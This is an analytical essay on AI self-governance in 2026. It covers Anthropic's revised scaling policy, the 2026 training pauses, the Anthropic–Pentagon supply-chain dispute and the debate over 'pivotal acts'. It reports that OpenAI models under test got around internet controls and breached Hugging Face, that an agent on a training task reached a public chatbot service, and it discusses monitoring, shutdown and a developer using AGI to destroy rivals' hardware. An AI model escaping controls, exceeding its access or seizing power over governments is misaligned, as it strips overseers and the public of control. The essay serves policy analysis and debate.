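Before 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as pairing capability levels with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable, backed by a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, removed the commitment to pause.

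Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It said that if one paused while the others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor quotes an executive's simpler explanation, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

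thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any developer's promises. In Anthropic's defence, it had always kept the power to revise its policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But at least one critic recalls employees repeatedly describing the policy as a firm promise to pause. A warning in the text is not much of a defence if the company's own staff were telling people something stronger.

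The timing also counts against self-enforcement. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it was tested. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals carry on, had not yet arisen. A promise to pause regardless of rivals matters most when rivals refuse to pause. But a company that gives up the promise in advance is at least honest about what it would do, and an honest weak promise may be safer than a strong one that regulators wrongly rely on.

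Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The changes both weakened and strengthened it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers at that level did not warrant such protection. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust, so no outsider can block a weaker version.

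### Who caught the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls separating them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

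Hugging Face detected the intruder first, contained it and disclosed the attack. OpenAI was in the best position to spot the breach, but it learned only after an investigation that its own models were responsible. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped.

After the breach, OpenAI was the first to restrict its own work. It said it would take its findings to the advisory group and the board committee. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August.

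Public authorities had ways to get involved. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. The group also says state attorneys general had obtained commitments from OpenAI covering the kind of safety and security decisions that led to the breach. These commitments give the states some leverage if officials decide to use it.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a new version.

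### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced three notable interruptions to training in the second half of 2026.

| Announced | Developer | What it stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success; also its largest planned run, until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach and signs that its Astra model had critical cyber capability |
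| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Better alignment and protection of its weights |

In August OpenAI was responding to an actual failure and a warning sign. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs. According to The Next Web, the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing work, so a run that would have cost $100 million in computing now costs about $120 million. This expense recurs with every such run, while a two-week pause is a one-time delay.

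The September pause followed further incidents. In one of them, an AI agent on a training task gained access to a public chatbot service, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the company itself would decide when to end the pause.

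OpenAI may have had less to lose by slowing down than it seemed. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. A company short of chips can use some of those freed by a pause to serve its customers. The safety reasons could still be true, but the shortage makes the pause weaker evidence of how much OpenAI would give up for safety.

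Anthropic's delay is better evidence on that point, because no incident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require higher standards of alignment and security before training its next models. He considered six weeks a substantial sacrifice in a race where leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. The pause came nine months after Anthropic gave up its binding promise to pause, so a developer may still pause without a binding commitment.

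Outsiders could hardly check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. But Anthropic had also told prospective investors about the delay in a filing on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. Securities law made this voluntary safety measure more credible, because a false statement in the filing could have brought legal trouble. For that reason, even this critic believed that some work had been postponed.

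Tech Trenches also doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. The company kept releasing products during the autumn, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, however, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The newsletter also mentions a longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

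The pauses show that companies sometimes make real sacrifices for safety when nobody forces them to, but they don't show that a company would stay paused for a year while a rival took its customers.

### Why developers act alone, and why they say it isn't enough

The best argument for self-enforcement is speed. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI published safeguards in November under which it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Its system also halts a training task automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. New York's new law, by comparison, will allow 72 hours just to report a critical incident. No court could act in 35 seconds, and the state wouldn't want to operate every company's emergency shutdown system.

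Developers know their own models better than the state does, which is a reason to prefer liability to licensing and also a reason to let developers enforce safety norms themselves. OpenAI, for example, had evidence about Astra's hacking ability before release.

The developers nevertheless say that acting alone is not enough. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which frontier developers must make a safety case and whether each case is adequate. It expects national regulation to be one way of doing this, and wants countries to harmonise their standards so that companies don't compete to be less careful.

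Amodei made the appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators inside the companies could help with the problem Tech Trenches raises, since they might see planned training dates and check whether a company kept to them. They would still need permission to publish what they saw, and someone would have to be willing to act on it.

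Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Amodei had announced an experiment in the second part of his essay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety and security research can continue. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, and the two often overlap. A legal waiting period would have the same problem unless an outsider made that decision.

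OpenAI published its own appeal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other developers were applying comparable standards.

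OpenAI prefers to set the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. The scores OpenAI published also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss a jump in ability, and companies might never agree on who had crossed it. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

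### The antitrust problem with slowing down together

If a developer would lose too much by slowing down alone, developers could agree to slow down together. Siddiqui reports that Altman raised this possibility at a staff meeting in September, though rivals might not agree. Such an agreement could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to produce less is a classic example. If several developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers could complain that the companies had kept better products off the market while still earning money from the old ones.

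A safety motive might not protect developers from antitrust liability if they agree to pause together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected that defence and said that anyone who wanted an exception from competition should ask Congress. A court might be more lenient toward a short AI pause in response to a specific danger than toward a permanent ban on bidding, but a company's lawyers would still have good reason to worry.

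Each developer can delay a model on its own, and companies can lobby together for a law that would delay everyone. Shared testing methods are probably easier to defend under antitrust law than shared release dates, because each company still decides when to sell its product. But the kinds of cooperation with the least legal risk also do the least to remove the advantage of releasing first. Companies that fear both their rivals and the antitrust authorities therefore have a selfish reason to want the state to impose a pause.

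### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors, as voluntary. The accord left room for future regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

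An external auditor could find problems that a company's own staff miss or prefer not to report. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would break a public promise but face no penalty under the accord. Chief executives may still keep their promises for fear of losing the president's favour, but enforcement would then depend on the president's interest in AI safety. AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

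Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. If she is right, auditors in voluntary programs will need more access each year to do the same job, while companies will have more secrets to protect.

By 4 December members of Congress were circulating several bills and drafts. The leading proposals would set federal safety standards and require developers to report incidents and accept continuous independent evaluation. Some lawmakers also want companies to keep a way to shut down their systems after a breach. Congress had not agreed on which proposals should become law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and intend to pursue binding rules, but Trump could still veto them.

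## Developers enforcing norms on their customers, including governments

Developers restrain themselves when they pause training, but they also restrain their customers through contract terms, refusals trained into the model, and control over who gets access. In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US military to two contract terms. The military declared the company a security risk, and two federal courts, applying different statutes, disagreed about whether the military could do so.

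### Who judges a breach, and who hears the appeal

A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a model. Anthropic's policy rules out certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The developer decides first whether a customer has broken the policy, and can end the service if it thinks so. A customer who disagrees can sue, but an ordinary subscriber would probably have a weak case because standard terms usually give the company wide discretion. A large customer can negotiate better terms.

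A developer can enforce a contract only if it can find out what the customer is doing, and Anthropic could not do this on military systems. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, came with a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The company therefore relied on the department to follow the norm it had written.

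Developers enforce some norms by training a model to refuse certain requests, and the model then applies those norms to each request it receives. Commercial versions of Claude also run with separate safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Usually no person judges the individual case. A user who is refused can reword the request or complain to the developer, but has no formal appeal.

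A complaint can get a developer to loosen its restrictions if the user is important enough. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to allow the uses the agency needed, and was still describing the problem as "almost resolved" during its later contract talks with the military. A lone researcher with the same problem would probably have waited longer.

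Developers can use access control earlier than their other tools, because they can turn a customer away before the customer has done anything wrong. They can also close the accounts of customers who break the rules, release a model to a few customers before the rest, or reserve risky capabilities for users they have vetted. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and later extended access to government partners. An applicant whom Anthropic turns down generally has no grounds for appeal, since a company is rarely obliged to sell to anyone. A banned customer can usually ask for a review, but the company that imposed the ban conducts it.

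Most AI users cannot appeal a developer's decision to an outside body, short of filing a lawsuit. They can switch to another developer, which is a reasonable remedy while several companies sell similar models, but less reasonable if all of them refuse the same thing.

A developer also loses control over access once a customer has its own copy of the model. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude after the military had installed it. Only the refusals trained into the model remain in the copy, and they became the central issue in one of the two court cases.

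### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. The Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, seemed satisfied with these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

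That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two restrictions. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. A supplier is in a good position to judge this because it knows how its product fails. On surveillance, Anthropic argued partly that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which is also a claim about the product. But it also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This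 second argument is about what the law should be, and a company has no special authority on that question.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He also said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the department, its partners or any other agency.

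Hegseth also mentioned the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president make companies give priority to national defence orders. The department might use it to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflict, since a product can hardly be both too dangerous for the military to use and so essential that the military must seize it. The department never tested whether the act allows this, but if it does, a developer could not even refuse to sell.

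Amodei rejected the demand on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

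The department issued two designation letters in early March. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that they led to two lawsuits because they relied on different statutes. One letter relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which protects the department's own sensitive systems. Anthropic challenged that letter, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth, before Judge Rita Lin in California. The other letter relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act that applies across federal procurement. Challenges under that act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

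Emil Michael, the official who wrote the four-page memorandum behind the designation, was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted it with worries about the ban. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the full value of the military agreement, and few developers could risk that much over two clauses in one contract.

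### Two statutes, two rulings

Judge Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 and the D.C. Circuit on 25 September.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk under the statute | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct the statute covers | Sabotage, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
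| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful, along with the wider bans | Designation stands |

Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She rejected the government's argument that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying so publicly. The restrictions had been in place for two years while agencies praised Claude, and officials had not raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The penalties came the day after Amodei's statement. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael complained in a memorandum of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

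She also found that Michael had misunderstood the technology when he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. A deployed model does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and the department tests each new model before using it. The government dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model in future. Lin answered that many defence suppliers could hide something harmful in an update. Anthropic differed from them in that it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

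Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert attacks, but Anthropic had openly insisted on its terms. The department had also skipped steps that Congress required, such as explaining why less intrusive measures would not work. The department's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Her ruling does not oblige the military to accept Anthropic's limits. She wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and it may end its contracts by lawful means. The department lost because it had also tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers.

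The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference by judges during an active military conflict. Anthropic had meanwhile asked the department to reconsider. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the department reaffirmed its own decision on 3 June. The state was therefore no more independent in judging appeals than a developer reviewing its own bans.

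According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September opinion, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, within the meaning of the 2018 act, by training it not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons, so a safety restriction adopted in good faith can still count as a supply-chain risk. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

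Katsas also accepted that the department could make a "clean break" without checking each use of Claude separately. He saw no retaliation, because the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through the company's years of public campaigning for AI safety and excluded it only after it refused the contract term.

Lin's order calls the limits in the military's usage policy purely contractual and says that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically, while the D.C. Circuit treated training as a means of enforcing them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The refusals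 described in Lin's order came from the commercial model at the disease-control agency, so they are weak evidence of how the military version would behave in combat.

The majority's worry is still partly justified. A company that can train a model to refuse one task can train its next model to refuse more, and the customer may not find out until it needs the model to work. Testing before deployment reduces this danger but does not remove it.

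Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering, so it should cover only similarly deceptive or subversive acts. In her view, Congress was thinking of foreign saboteurs, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

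Her argument looks stronger when applied to ordinary software. The National Law Review points out that a company selling online software can cut off customers who don't pay, and one that issues updates can change how its product works. The majority's reading might make either company a supply-chain risk. It would also seem to cover every major AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. If nearly every supplier meets the definition, the government can choose which ones to exclude and might choose its critics.

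The ruling also gives developers a bad incentive. A contract term on a classified system depends on the customer's honesty, while a trained refusal can prevent the forbidden use. But the D.C. Circuit held the trained refusal against Anthropic. A company that wants federal work therefore has a reason to put its safety norms only in its contracts, where they are less likely to prevent forbidden uses.

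The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's decision protects Anthropic from the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues in its petition that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", that the Secretary bypassed the act's notice requirements, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation.

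Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse it, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, Law360). The court had not yet announced a decision.

### Refusing a sale and controlling what happens afterwards

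The government argues that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic, and that soldiers would bear the consequences if the company's judgement were wrong. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the constitutional argument that military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). Another argument is practical: a military that buys from ten developers could end up with ten sets of rules about what its equipment may do, and a commander would have to know all of them.

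The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. The institute backed the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its point is fair, but the risk is also a good reason for the government to buy from another vendor.

Anthropic's position is that a supplier may decline to provide what it thinks is unsafe. If an engine maker believed its engine would fail above a certain temperature, the air force would want to know and would not expect the maker to certify it anyway. Anthropic's claim about autonomous weapons is similar. The phrase "all lawful uses" also does not specify who decides what is lawful. On a classified system, the government's own lawyers decide first, and outsiders may never learn what they decided.

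Both arguments can be right, because refusing a sale is different from controlling how a customer uses the product after buying it. When a developer declines to sell, the elected government keeps all its authority and loses one supplier. When a developer keeps a say over use, it does take some of the decision for itself. How much it takes depends on the arrangement:

- A limit in the contract binds the customer only because the customer agreed to it, and the customer can look for better terms when the contract ends.
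- A refusal trained into the model is a feature of the product. If the developer discloses it and the customer can test for it, the customer knows what it is buying. An undisclosed refusal could fail a commander at the worst moment.
- A live veto lets the developer decide in the middle of an operation. It gives the developer the most power and is the hardest to defend.

Anthropic relied mostly on contract limits. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025 its leaders told the department to call in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. They may have meant this as a concession, since the alternative was no exceptions at all. But a company executive would have been deciding by telephone whether a military operation could go ahead, and the department had good reason to reject that. Michael also complained that an unnamed Anthropic executive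 had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. This complaint is weaker, because Anthropic took no action to stop the use and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

When a customer depends on a product, refusing to supply it can be hard to distinguish from controlling its use. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude overnight from systems that troops were relying on, it would have affected their operations as much as a veto. A notice period solves most of this problem. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department gave itself six months to switch and kept using the product during that time, although it had called it an unacceptable risk.

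Like any customer, the government can refuse Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere. But when it tells other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, or threatens to force Anthropic to sell to it, it is acting as a sovereign and needs a legal basis and a fair procedure. Even the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not cover Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers did not defend.

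Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, but the military kept its access to AI. MeriTalk reported that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google. A developer can keep its own model out of a use it considers dangerous, and perhaps draw public attention to the danger, but it cannot stop the use if a rival will supply a model. But if Congress banned AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, "all lawful uses" would exclude it whichever company supplied the model.

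## Forcing rival developers to stop: the argument over pivotal acts

Some AI safety researchers have argued that a developer may eventually have to stop its rivals by force. Such a pivotal act would rely on very powerful AI and could involve sabotage, threats or other means that no law authorises. The leading developers did not appear to be planning one when researchers debated the idea in 2022 and 2023.

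### The case for force, and Critch's answer

The AI researcher Andrew Critch set out the argument in 2022 in order to refute it, having heard it from dozens of people. It runs as follows:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could cause human extinction unless its developers align it carefully with human values.
2. If the first developer to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
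3. Therefore the first developer should use its AGI to destroy the hardware of the others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends the second premise in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Because suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expects that within two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to as well. He argues that if the largest companies all held back, they would only delay this, and that building a weak, safe AI would not help because the other projects would continue. His usual example of an act that would stop them is destroying all the world's AI chips, though he calls this a mild overestimate of the power required and says he does not advocate it. He believes that no AI weak enough to be safe could carry out an act that would work.

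Critch accepts both premises, except that he would change the second to say that the world, not the developer, "lets" other projects continue. A developer with a safe AGI need not stop the other projects itself. On the way to AGI it will probably discover other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to neutral, influential people who had doubted such things were possible. Those people can then help bring in regulation. Companies would still offer advice and technology, but no single company would have to do all the work or make every judgement.

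Critch also argues that the intention to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before anyone acts on it. The developer has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which then withdraw their support. As the company grows, its staff start to distrust newcomers who question the plan. If the team eventually controls a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use the system quickly, before competitors can defend themselves, and may act rashly.

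Rivals would hear of the plan, if only from employees who changed jobs. They would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and each would want to reach AGI first. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a careful developer with a careless rival got 1 out of a prize of 10. If the winner shut the loser down and took everything, the careful developer would get nothing, and the gain from skipping safeguards would rise from 4 to 5. One reader of Critch's post doubted that such plans would add much to the race, since developers already have strong reasons to hurry. That may be true of commercial competition, but a company that expects a physical attack might also ask its government for protection, which could draw armies into the race.

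Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly, and less destructively than with explosives, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or a country builds AGI recklessly. But he objects to AI developers planning and holding this capability. A company that invaded other people's property would be frightening enough without AI. If it relied on an AGI to do so, it would also have to trust that the AGI was not deceiving it.

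### Whether governments would act in time

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the world had not banned even gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had plenty of ideas for regulating it and had seen frightening demonstrations. He considered AI harder to regulate, because its dangers are less obvious than those of a plague and there is far more money in it.

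Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, makes a similar argument in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). Early in 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. He reasoned that if they could not get governments to coordinate after a pandemic that had killed millions, they would not manage it for AI. By October 2022 he thought they had achieved almost nothing.

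Pandemic policy is only one case, and readers of Soares's post offered others in which governments had responded sensibly to a threat, including the repairs before the year 2000 computer bug, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. Another reader pointed out that campaigners usually allow six to ten years for a major reform, so Soares had judged the practice run very early. A reader in the same discussion quoted Yudkowsky's answer that nuclear weapons were easier to control because they did not make anyone rich, whereas AI produces more and more wealth until it becomes dangerous, at a point nobody knows.

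Later events have not settled the matter. About a year after his first comment, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for it, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which is still far from a worldwide ban. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, still treats a minimal or counterproductive response as quite likely. The Hugging Face breach was the kind of warning Critch had in mind, though much smaller than a pandemic. By December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law letting officials stop a training run.

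How quickly governments can act may matter more than whether they are willing to. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Soares says he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but that without one the task falls to whoever is there. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, expected AI to go from matching top scientists to far surpassing them in one to five years, and he thought most governance plans needed about fifty. A reader answered that arms control had often moved faster. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and countries signed it in 1972, and the New START nuclear treaty took about two years. But the biological weapons treaty is a mixed precedent, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a large scale.

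Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of acting together. He thought that aiming to act alone made success "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely, even after allowing for how rivals would react. If that means at least 100 times more likely, joint action can have at most a 1% chance of success, since no probability exceeds 100%. Someone who thinks governments have a 5% chance of succeeding together could still believe that acting alone has better odds, but they couldn't accept Wentworth's ratio.

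### A developer would have to defeat or replace governments

Destroying the world's AI chips once would not be enough, because people could make more. One commenter asked what the developer would do next, since every government would treat it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their chip factories in a more hostile world. The developer's AI would therefore need to be able to defeat their armed forces, and the developer would then have to govern, or control those who did. The commenter doubted that building such an AI safely was any easier than persuading governments to regulate.

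Wentworth replied that a pivotal act need not involve a war. An AI might change public opinion or create a lasting obstacle to making new chips. The commenter considered mass persuasion another way of taking over government, and expected people to get around any obstacle. The objection about taking over government seems right, because a developer that can prevent every country from doing something its government wants to do has taken a power that normally belongs to states, even without a war.

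The developer might also run out of time before it could act. Another commenter, drawing on experience with engineering projects, argued that thinking of a solution takes about 1% of the effort and making it work takes the rest. Even a brilliant AI would need new machines, and people would have to spend months or years ordering parts, building factories and fixing mistakes. Suppliers and employees would notice, and the nearest state could seize the project. Extremely capable robots might shorten the work, but the plan depends on surprise, so each month of preparation would make it riskier.

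*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) proposes an alternative in which many institutions reach the same result together. Critch imagines a far more secure internet, together with a network of devices that would physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act for one company to impose this on the world, so he suggests a "pivotal process" in which several states and companies each design, build or install a part of it. He does not predict that this will succeed, but he thinks it would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because no company would alarm everyone by planning to do it alone.

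Yudkowsky replied under the post that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said someone would have to monitor every computer in the world and deal with countries that refused. He asked what violence Critch envisaged against those countries, and how anyone could be sure that the resulting world authority would stay friendly to its citizens. These questions apply to any system that tries to stop dangerous AI everywhere, including one run by elected governments.

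*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) argues that once developers have given up on pivotal acts, a safe AGI does nothing by itself to prevent an unsafe one, so regulation must prevent it unless defence against hostile AI turns out to be easier than attack. One reader objected that a regime able to block unauthorised AI permanently would have to outlast every state in history, and that its rulers could use its surveillance against dissidents. The author expected democracy and free expression to survive, though some industries and researchers would lose freedoms, as they do under many other laws.

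A public regime has courts, elections and rival officials that might restrain it. After a successful pivotal act, only the developer's self-restraint would limit what it did. Soares recognises this danger and says that those who carry out the act must not decide humanity's future, but should hand that decision over to some healthy process once the emergency has passed. However, nobody could make them do so. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had been tested, and a company with power over every government would be far more tempted to abandon its commitments.

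Some readers suggested a compromise, in which a developer first tries to persuade governments and keeps force in reserve. One of them conceded that the outcome would then depend on when the developer lost patience, which could be very soon. The compromise would also cause most of the distrust that Critch describes, since rivals would know about the reserve plan. Yudkowsky himself appealed to states in 2023, when *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for a halt to large training runs, which governments would enforce by restricting and tracking the chips.

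### The unilateralist's curse

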